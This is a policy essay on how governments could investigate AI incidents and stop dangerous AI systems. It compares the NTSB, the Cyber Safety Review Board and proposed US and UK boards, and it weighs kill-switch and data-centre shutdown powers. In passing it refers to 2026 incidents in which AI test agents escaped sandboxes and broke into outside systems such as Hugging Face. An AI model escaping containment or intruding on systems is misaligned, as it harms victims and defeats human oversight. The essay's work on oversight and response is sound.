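After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose its outside investigators and set the terms of their work. An airline can't do this after a crash. In most rich countries, a permanent public body investigates serious transport accidents, and its staff work for neither the airline nor the regulator. Several American politicians want a similar body for AI, but the country's one attempt to create one for computer security lasted less than three years.

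### Finding causes without assigning blame

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its staff of about 400 establish the probable cause and recommend changes. They do not decide who was legally at fault, and nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

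One reason for this separation is that a mechanic who fears prosecution will say less about a missed inspection. Another is that people tend to blame only the last person who made a mistake. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June 2026 would be easy to blame for what followed. An investigator looking for causes would also ask why the alarm seemed minor to them, what they had been instructed to do, and who had decided that the people on call should make that judgement.

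Nobody gets immunity as a result. Victims can still sue, the Federal Aviation Administration can still suspend a pilot's licence, and prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to make their own case from the facts. If the attorney general finds signs that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over from the NTSB. AI investigators would need a similar rule, because misuse and unintended behaviour can look alike for days or much longer. In aviation, after TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, the FBI spent 16 months looking for a bomb or a missile while the NTSB studied the wreckage. The NTSB eventually traced the explosion to a fuel tank.

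The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can come from one party, and at least three must have relevant technical expertise. At first the board depended on the Department of Transportation for money and administration, although it often had to criticise that department's agencies. Congress ended that dependence in 1974.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take charge of the wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas. They also need the manufacturer's help, because it knows the aircraft best. The manufacturer and the airline can therefore send engineers, but not lawyers or insurers, to help gather facts. NTSB staff write the analysis themselves. The same arrangement would work well for AI. OpenAI's engineers would still have to explain how they had set up the test, but they would have no say over which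 weeks the investigators examined or what they published.

Subpoenas help only if the evidence exists. The NTSB can usually reconstruct a flight because the Federal Aviation Administration makes airlines carry flight recorders. An AI investigator would similarly depend on a regulator or legislature to make developers keep their agents' logs.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. The transportation secretary can reject any addressed to the department, but must reply within 90 days and give reasons for each rejection. By the NTSB's count, recipients have adopted more than four-fifths of its recommendations, some of them quickly. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about helicopter routes in March, long before it had finished investigating, and the government accepted them within days.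 Other recommendations have taken decades. The NTSB started calling for automatic train-stopping systems after a collision in Connecticut in 1969, but Congress did not make them compulsory until 2008, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), modelled on the NTSB, in May 2021. It began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its members were senior officials and executives from technology and security companies, who all had other jobs. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to co-operate.

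The board completed three reviews. The first, in 2022, concerned Log4j, free software that was built into products worldwide and had a serious flaw. The board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies by tricking staff and taking over phone numbers. The board urged regulators to make phone companies check more carefully before moving a customer's number to a new device. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules on this three months later, though it had been considering them since 2021.

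At a January 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), security executive Tarah Wheeler criticised these two reports, calling their conclusions simple and consensus-based. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked like the board, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration would investigate crashes alongside Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Airlines executive in charge of revenue.

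The third report, published that April, was much tougher. In 2023, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The board also found that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers might have got the key, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and left it uncorrected for months while the board kept asking about it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft also tied part of its executives' pay to security.

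The Microsoft review is the best evidence that an outside body can find things a company leaves out of its own account, even without subpoenas. But Microsoft sells a great deal to the US government and had strong reasons to co-operate. A company with less to lose could have refused to answer.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into American telephone companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that described the decision as part of a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department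 predicted that the replacements would tell the president what he wanted to hear.

The board also lost experience. One dismissed member said it had taken the board a few years to work out how to run investigations, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start the Salt Typhoon review from scratch.

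The board was easy to dismiss because it existed only by presidential order. Two years earlier, DHS had asked Congress to put it in law with *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress had not done so. Even the draft bill would have kept the board within the department.

A law offers some protection, but less than it appears to. In May 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The NTSB carried on because it still had other members, a budget from Congress and hundreds of permanent investigators, none of which the CSRB had.

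### Senator Markey's bill

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. As Johnson (2026) describes it in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the board would be much closer to the NTSB than the CSRB was.

| | NTSB | CSRB, 2022–25 | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
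| Created by | Act of Congress | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms | Officials and company executives, working part-time | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms |
| Party limit | Three from one party | None | Three from one party |
| Subpoenas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal fault | Does not assign it | Did not assign it | Would not assign it |

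The board's staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It could investigate near misses, which the bill describes as "narrowly averted" unauthorised hacks by agents. It could also look for weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. The power to examine federal oversight matters because an investigator that can examine only companies will tend to attribute every incident to them.

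Markey argues that the public is learning about AI incidents piecemeal because companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures. The Australian breach, which became public in the same week, supports his argument.

Yet Markey's board might have had no authority over that breach. Its reviews would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and an Australian statistics portal is not an American federal system. Hugging Face would be a borderline case. The US government treats information technology as a critical sector, but it is debatable whether a site that hosts AI models is critical. The emphasis on hacking would also exclude harm that an agent caused with a valid login. A simple remedy would be to let the board investigate any serious control incident at a US-based developer, wherever the victim is.

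The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses and could reintroduce it, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Some Republicans are interested in the idea. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties made a separate proposal in November, during a series of technology outages.

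A July bill on Senator Mark Warner's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" inside NIST. The director of NIST, the commerce secretary and the director of CISA would each choose members. This arrangement might work for giving advice but would be awkward for an investigation. If CAISSI had tested a model and missed the behaviour that later caused an incident, people chosen by CAISSI's superiors would have to say so.

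#### Objections

Some Republicans and industry groups think the government should make better use of the laws it has. They made this case about AI legislation in general at a House hearing on 2 December, which Johnson (2026) covers in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. Representative Eric Burlison doubted the value of rules that take two or three years to write, because he expected the technology to look entirely different by then. Neil Chilson of the non-profit Abundance Institute wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to be more aggressive. He also argued that the incidents came from human decisions, since people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. He said the law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care.

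Burlison's point is a weak objection to a board that would make no rules. Chilson's point is a good reason to have an investigator, because a court cannot judge whether a developer took reasonable care until someone has established what its staff knew and decided. At present, the developer usually establishes those facts itself.

The technology industry raised more specific concerns about subpoenas at the 2024 hearing on the CSRB. John Miller, representing a trade association of 80 companies, said some of its members feared that competitors on the board would gain an advantage, and that subpoena power could make this worse. Wheeler agreed that the existing board should not have subpoena power, but thought an independent board with full-time investigators should. Markey's design mostly deals with this problem, provided the five members hold no shares in AI companies.

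Miller also wanted Congress to exempt everything companies gave the board from freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits and enforcement. This would make companies more forthcoming, but it would also protect them more than the NTSB's rules protect airlines. If OpenAI's logs became unusable in court because an investigator had seen them, Hugging Face could lose the evidence it needed to recover its costs. Congress could instead protect what engineers say in interviews and what the board concludes, and leave the original logs available to anyone with a legal right to them.

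The board would also have to decide which incidents to investigate. With perhaps thousands of escapes from test environments in one summer, it could look at only a few. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the senators that part of the NTSB's power comes from choosing its own cases, and recommended clear public criteria for choosing them. Without such criteria, ministers or companies could steer the board away from an embarrassing incident before an investigation began.

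### Independence from ministers

CAISSI would probably supply much of the technical expertise for any federal investigation, but its independence is in doubt. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, although CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department.

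The administration hired a director for CAISSI in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives.

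A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run CAISSI about six months before. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers.

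Critics see the new arrangement as politicisation. They worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, and that political loyalty could affect decisions about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others think the change could give a neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI needs influence, because a team with $10 million and no permanent director, several layers down in a large department, would struggle to get a president's attention during an emergency.

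Both readings may be right, because they concern different jobs. An adviser who helps the president decide what to do about an escaped agent should be close to the White House, but an investigator should not be, because one question after an incident will be whether the White House ignored a warning. The end of publication is the most worrying detail. There may be good reasons to withhold some results, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, but if nothing is published, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered the findings.

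Congress could help by giving CAISSI a secure legal basis. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee approved a bill to establish a federal AI centre in law. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House proposal to give the centre $300 million over three years, about ten times its current rate of funding, and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The proposal would also override state AI laws, which Democrats have criticised.

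AISI is also inside a government department, and no law guarantees its independence. It has still been fairly open, including about its own failed test, and it published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the prime minister on its website the day after the letter was dated. But a future minister could order it to stop being so open. A legal duty to publish findings, with a narrow exception for dangerous details, would make interference easier to see.

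### Independence from industry

AISI's dependence on AI companies may be a bigger problem than its dependence on ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. They consider AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but they think its way of working is under threat because it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers.

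A tester in this position can report a bug fairly easily, because the developer wants to know about it. It is harder to tell the public that the developer's managers ignored a warning, because the developer could then take longer to share its next model. The tester's staff can see this risk without being threatened. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry after the Hugging Face break-in.

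*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee, whose members come from three parties, praised AISI's work but found that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

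Staff are another link to industry. Few people understand how frontier models behave, and most of them work for the companies that make those models or could get a job there. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it one of AISI's successes that it attracted such people while paying less than companies do. If a government refused to hire them, its investigators could not tell a good explanation of a model's behaviour from a bad one.

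Herr made the same point about cyber investigators, arguing that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would be too far removed from the technology to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside from a case. The CSRB did something similar when its deputy chair, a Google executive, took no part in the Microsoft review. AI investigators should also have to sell their shares in developers, which can be worth far more than a government salary, and wait before joining a company they have investigated.

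### Can AISI be both a tester and a regulator?

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The case for leaving AISI as it is depends on companies' trust. They let its scientists study unreleased models partly because nothing the scientists find leads directly to a fine. If AISI could punish companies, they might send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend, and share only what the law required. Britain also has limited leverage because, as the committee notes, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the best models.

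On the other hand, expertise without authority has limits, and a new regulator would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists. In the United States, the campaign group ControlAI proposed in 2025 that CAISI's predecessor become a licensing agency outside the Commerce Department. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) recommended commissioners from both parties, confirmed by the Senate for staggered terms, and suggested that fees from AI companies could fund the agency. Compulsory fees would make the agency less dependent on annual budget negotiations, but they could also make it reluctant to shrink the industry that paid for it, unless Congress set the amount and companies had no say in it.

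The right to examine a model can be separated from the power to punish its developer. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access and leave penalties to another regulator. AISI would then no longer need to please companies to keep its access, and companies would have less to fear from its scientists than from an inspector who could fine them. They would still be somewhat warier than they are now, since the regulator would presumably read AISI's reports.

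Making AISI the accident investigator would be harder to justify. If it had tested a model before release and the model later broke into a hospital's computers, AISI would have to judge whether its own tests were good enough. Aviation avoids this conflict by having separate bodies certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

### One agency or several?

A government could still put emergency response, regulation and investigation in one agency, and there are practical arguments for doing so.

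| | One agency | Separate agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff already have the logs and know whom to call | Each handover costs time, and evidence can disappear in between |
| Candour | An engineer who helps to contain an incident is also talking to the body that may fine the company | Investigators can promise that they will not punish anyone |
| Accountability | Everyone knows who is responsible, but the agency has to investigate its own mistakes | Each can criticise the others, but each can also blame the others |

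Speed is the best argument for having a single agency both respond and investigate, but it applies mainly to the first few days, when someone has to stop the agents and warn victims. The NTSB often takes a year or more to explain a crash, and the wait endangers nobody if the board issues urgent recommendations along the way. The main risk is losing evidence, which investigators could avoid by joining the response on the first day as observers, with authority to order companies to preserve logs but no role in deciding what to switch off.

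An investigator separate from the regulator would clearly get more candid accounts of what caused an incident, although companies would still not be completely open, because their lawyers would know that victims could sue over the same facts. The separation would help most with individual engineers, who could describe a bad decision without giving evidence to the regulator that might punish it. Confidential reporting works in aviation for a similar reason.

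A separate investigator also improves accountability, as long as the law clearly sets out who does what. Governments will make mistakes in these incidents, as Australia's did with OpenAI's email. The prime minister's own department then reviewed the Australian response. It was frank about some of the failings, but an outside investigator would have been more convincing, especially on what ministers' offices did. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission after Three Mile Island for this reason.

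A separate investigation agency is expensive. The NTSB spends roughly $140 million a year, fourteen times CAISSI's budget. A country with few AI incidents could not keep even a small team of investigators busy, but it could add a few AI specialists to an agency it already has. The Dutch Safety Board, which covers almost every kind of accident, published an investigation in 2021 into how flaws in products from the American company Citrix had exposed Dutch organisations to hackers. It addressed its recommendations to software manufacturers as well as the government.

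## What powers should it have to stop an AI system?

A response body may have to stop an AI agent within hours, whereas an accident investigator can wait weeks for a developer's records. The body needs legal powers in case the developer refuses, disagrees about the danger or can't be reached. These powers range in severity from demanding information, which might take a company's engineers an afternoon to provide, to ordering a data centre to close, which could also shut down a hospital's computers.

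### Five powers, from mild to severe

A government could borrow from British and European proposals and make an order harder to give the more harm it would cause.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information and the preservation of logs | Reasonable suspicion that a company's agents were involved in an incident | The response body's duty officer | Officials may use the information only for the incident |
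| Enter premises and examine systems | The company refuses to answer, or might destroy evidence | A judge, or the head of the response body if waiting would cause harm | A warrant that lists what inspectors may examine |
| Require a fix | Evidence of a particular fault that could cause a repeat | The regulator | A right of appeal |
| Suspend a test or a model | Agents are still breaking their limits, or a fix has failed | The head of the response body | The order lapses after 72 hours unless a judge extends it |
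| Order a data centre or cloud provider to cut service | A danger of large-scale harm that the developer can't or won't stop | A minister, on the response body's advice | Court review within days, a report to parliament, an end date and compensation for bystanders |

The trigger for an order should depend on what the order would cost if it proved unnecessary. An order is justified when the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm it would prevent, exceeds that cost. Suppose an escaped agent might do £2 billion of damage. If pausing a developer's test costs £100,000, the chance of that damage has to be above one in 20,000 to justify the pause. If closing a data centre for a day costs its customers £50 million, the chance has to be above one in 40. These figures are invented, but they show why thin evidence could be enough for the head of the response body to pause a test but not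 for anyone to close a data centre.

A right to information would probably have made the most difference in July 2026, because an official could have told every large developer to search its logs and keep whatever it found.

The power to enter premises matters less at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, because the developer's office contains little to inspect and the logs may be on servers in another country. An inspector needs a login to read the records and an engineer to explain them. A right of entry is mainly useful against a company that denies having had an incident.

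An order to fix a fault should specify the result and leave the method to the company. For example, officials can require that test agents have no route to the internet by Friday, and then check. If officials instead prescribe how to retrain the model and that method fails, the company can say it followed the order.

Suspending a test usually affects only the developer, while suspending a public model affects everyone who has built something on it. It should therefore be easier to suspend a test. But many governments have less power over tests than over released products.

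An order to a cloud provider could close one customer's account, or isolate the machines that customer rents, while leaving the rest of the data centre running. The United States has a precedent for intervening in private computers under a judge's supervision. In April 2021, a federal court let the FBI remove malicious software from hundreds of privately owned email servers and notify the owners afterwards. The FBI had to tell the court which software it would remove, which kept the operation limited.

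### British proposals for emergency powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, called for emergency powers in September 2025, before any of the major incidents. In its report, which Gevao summarises for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied on voluntary commitments that were "imperfect and fragile".

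The centre wanted a British AI bill that would let the government, in a crisis, demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and limit the use of their models if it had to. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The centre took the framework from Britain's plans for biological threats, partly because COVID-19 had shown the value of preparing for unlikely disasters.

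A power to "direct" a company could cover almost anything from a telephone call to a shutdown. That breadth would help in an unforeseen emergency. But a court would have little basis for judging an order unless Parliament also defined the power's purpose and how long an order could last.

Ministers already have one general emergency power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security and existing law is not enough. The regulations expire within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. These are good limits, but the threshold is so high that the government did not use the power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials would also have to draft the regulations while the agent was still running.

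In June 2026, MPs proposed a more specific power, which Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put it forward as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 others sponsored it, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. Sobel, in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in it, on reasonable grounds to believe three things:

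- there is a security or operational compromise of an important network or information system
- an AI system has caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have to install whatever equipment they needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. These duties are the best part of the proposal, because a shutdown order is useless if nobody at the data centre can tell whether it is genuine or knows how to carry it out.

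The trigger is less well designed. Sobel counted an AI system only if it was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. OpenAI's test agents were available to neither, so the power would not have covered July's break-in even if the agents had been running in London. The power would also not cover an agent that did great damage through a valid login, unless a court accepted that as an "operational compromise".

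The safeguards also have a gap. A company could ask the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation only after a minister had used separate enforcement powers against it on suspicion of breaking the rules. A data centre that promptly obeyed a shutdown order would have to seek an ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation. The amendment also set no end date for a shutdown and made no provision for the data centre's customers. The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers were making a similar demand by September.

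The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a broader view in its November report. Four of the ten gaps it identified affect the government's ability to stop an AI system:

- no legal right of access to models
- too little control over how developers train, contain and use models before release
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse

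Each of these gaps makes the others worse. Ministers who could halt a model but had no right to examine it would have to rely on the developer's description of the danger. A right to examine models only after release would come too late for an incident like July's. The committee wants containment before release to be enforceable, whereas companies can ignore the NCSC's advice.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also raised the possibility of a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This would be a useful addition to emergency powers, because the developer can nearly always act first. The developer's staff would have to stop a dangerous agent without waiting for an official order, and a court could later decide whether they had acted quickly enough. The committee accepted that no single approach would be sufficient.

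### What the government has answered

The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said that a British switch would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

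Britain could not rely on an off switch to deal with a worldwide danger, but many incidents would be much smaller. An agent might be attacking other companies from machines rented in Slough, or deleting appointments at a hospital in Leeds. Stopping it in Britain would help the victims, whatever was happening in other countries.

In August the government also proposed a power that could serve part of the same purpose. It would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier, restrict their use of its products, or disable equipment they had already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the power would cover sectors including health, energy, water, transport and data centres. The power is based on the law Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company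 Huawei in its 5G networks.

If an AI model counts as a supplier's product, as seems likely, a minister could order power companies to stop using one that had become dangerous. The order would remove the model from places where a failure would do the most damage, but the model would keep running elsewhere, and its developer could still test it internally.

In October, Narayan warned that a major attack similar to Australia's Medicare breach was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) also quotes his promise to "legislate wherever necessary". The AI amendment followed a week later. If Smith is right about its reach, it could give ministers some form of the milder powers in the table, once they have written the regulations.

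Governments usually take up to two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to the November report is due by about 18 January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he set out principles that included people being able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Byrne, who chairs the committee, said the principles echo many of those in its report. Burnham attached no legal power to them, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

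### Powers already in force in the EU and the United States

The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

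These powers were designed for a regulator. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company, which has a right to be heard before a decision. These steps are reasonable when officials are deciding whether a model should stay on sale, but they would take too long if an AI agent were moving between hospitals' computer systems. The Act's chapter on these models doesn't give the Commission the power to issue urgent interim orders like those it can give large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

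The powers may also not apply to internal tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Testing an unreleased model in a sandbox appears to fit that description, and some lawyers have argued that the incidents of 2026 fall outside the Act for this reason.

One reply is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents acted in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial that somebody runs outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't sound like an accidental escape. A stronger reply relies on the Act's preamble, which exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use doesn't affect people's rights. If an agent read someone's medical records, the exemption presumably wouldn't apply. However, a preamble only helps courts to interpret a law and can't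 override its text.

If the companies win the argument, the Commission's powers will begin only when a model is released. A response body needs at least the power to demand information about an internal test that has affected somebody outside the company.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but it can use export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The government reportedly used them against an Anthropic model in 2026. The Commerce Department can impose the licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did in August 2022 to restrict the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China. Companies have limited scope to challenge these decisions in court, because Congress exempted such decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review.

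Export controls are quick but badly suited to a control incident. They govern who can receive a technology, whereas the problem in July was what a developer's agents were doing on American machines. An export order could cut off customers in Canada or Britain while the agents kept running in California. It also has weaker safeguards than most of the British proposals, because officials don't need a judge's approval and the affected company may be the only one that knows about the order.

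### Copies that nobody can recall

No order can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, somebody posted it on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded it.

A government could still make the model harder to use by ordering large hosting sites to remove the files and cloud providers to stop running it, although people with suitable hardware could run it themselves. This might be worthwhile if most of the harm came from careless users, who would probably switch to another model, but the orders would have much less effect on a determined attacker or an agent that had copied itself to private machines.

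A power to delay the publication of an open-weight model for a few weeks while experts test it would therefore achieve more than a power to ban it afterwards. The delay would hold up researchers and small companies that rely on open models, so it should have a fixed limit and apply only to the most capable ones. Such a rule in Britain would not bind Chinese developers, which make the best open-weight models.

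### Harm to hospitals and other users

A data centre may serve thousands of organisations that have nothing to do with the incident. In July 2022, extreme heat knocked out two data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', one of London's largest hospital trusts. Staff lost access to electronic records, went back to paper and postponed appointments. Restoring every system took weeks. An emergency order that closed the wrong building could have similar effects.

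Officials can reduce this risk by starting with the narrowest order that might work. They could close an account first, then isolate machines, then suspend a model, and close a building only if those steps failed. They also need to know in advance who depends on each site. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

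A hospital trust that relies on an AI agent to arrange operations needs another way to arrange them in case the model is suspended, just as it needs a generator in case the electricity fails. A regulator could require this backup before any emergency. The backup would also make ministers more willing to suspend a model, because fewer patients would suffer if the alarm turned out to be false.

The government should compensate bystanders even if the order to stop the AI system was justified, because they did nothing wrong and the public benefited from their loss. It should compensate the developer only if the order was unreasonable, because otherwise taxpayers would be insuring companies against the consequences of their own tests. If the developer was careless, the government could recover from it what it paid to bystanders.

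### Abuse of the power

A government could also use an emergency order for political ends. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days during mass protests. As more people get news and advice from AI models, a minister might be tempted, just before an election, to suspend one that criticised the government.

The proposed British power over suppliers lacks a safeguard in the earlier law on telecoms equipment, which required ministers to identify a supplier publicly as a security risk. Martin reports that under the proposal, ministers would not have to name the supplier they were blocking or send it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company that received the order from discussing it. A supplier that doesn't know about an order can't challenge it, and journalists can't ask whether it was justified. Secrecy may still be necessary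 for a short time, for example while hospitals replace equipment that a hostile state could sabotage.

Sobel's seven-day deadline for reporting to Parliament is a much better model. The minister could withhold details that would help an attacker and give them privately to a judge.

The trigger should be worded to depend on what a system has done, such as entering a computer without permission or continuing to run after its operator tried to stop it. A model's opinions should never be enough. As further protection, a minister could be allowed to close a data centre only after the response body's technical staff had stated in writing that the conditions were met. A minister who wanted to abuse the power would then need their co-operation as well as a judge's.

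### When the developer is abroad

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The UK Parliament can pass a law that applies to foreign companies, but UK officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas and switch off an AI system.

Britain could act on whatever is within its borders. Ministers could order a British data centre to stop running the developer's agents, tell hospitals to disconnect them, and fine the developer's British subsidiary. Network operators could block traffic from known addresses, although an agent that had rented machines in several countries could switch to other addresses. These measures would protect possible victims but would not stop the agents at their source.

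Stopping the system would require help from the developer or its home government. An agreement in force since October 2022 lets British investigators demand data directly from American companies, but only to deal with serious crime. It is poorly suited to a control incident in which nobody intended to commit a crime. A request to the US government could also reach an official who was willing to help but had no power to give a developer orders.

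Britain also depends on other governments to let AI systems keep running. If Washington ordered an American company to suspend a model, British users could lose it overnight without their government having any say. In a related article, Kelly argues that British firms need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. Building a British alternative would take years, but a hospital could arrange a second supplier fairly soon.

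### Protocols agreed in advance

Chatham House argues that countries should settle these questions before a crisis, because crises usually speed up plans that already exist. Its example is the 2016 international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. A full American-led draft had been ready for years before governments adopted the agreement. Chatham House wants similar "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI, with a fixed core and optional parts that governments can match to the crisis.

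The example supports having a draft ready, but it is less relevant to the first night of an incident. The phase-down takes place over decades, so governments had time to debate the details. A duty officer who needs a foreign cloud provider to isolate some machines cannot wait for ministers to adopt even a well-drafted treaty, so the agreement has to be in force already.

Chatham House also recommends more practical steps, namely emergency contacts between decision-makers, joint exercises, and rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries. It suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could host the teams. Starting with allies is realistic, since Chatham House thinks binding global rules on autonomous systems are decades away at best. But it would probably leave China out.

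Chatham House also wants governments to have emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs, subject to judicial limits and transparency. These powers would include rapid demands for data and temporary restrictions on a company's operations. Automatic activation makes sense for data demands, and for calls to foreign counterparts, because a false alarm would waste only a few hours. But a person should decide whether to suspend a widely used model, because the trigger might be wrong and an attacker who learned what it was could set it off deliberately.

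An international arrangement of this sort already exists for computer crime. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, which came into force in 2004, must keep a contact point open day and night and help one another to preserve electronic evidence. The United States, Britain and Australia belong to it, but China does not. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it commits them to much less. Burnham's Manchester Compact is still only a proposal.

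| | What it commits signers to do in an incident | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Answer requests at any hour; preserve evidence quickly | Covers criminal investigations, so it may not apply when nobody intended a crime |
| Paris Call | Share alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits; the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet; the draft principles include quick reporting and the ability to step in | Britain hopes for agreement in 2027 |

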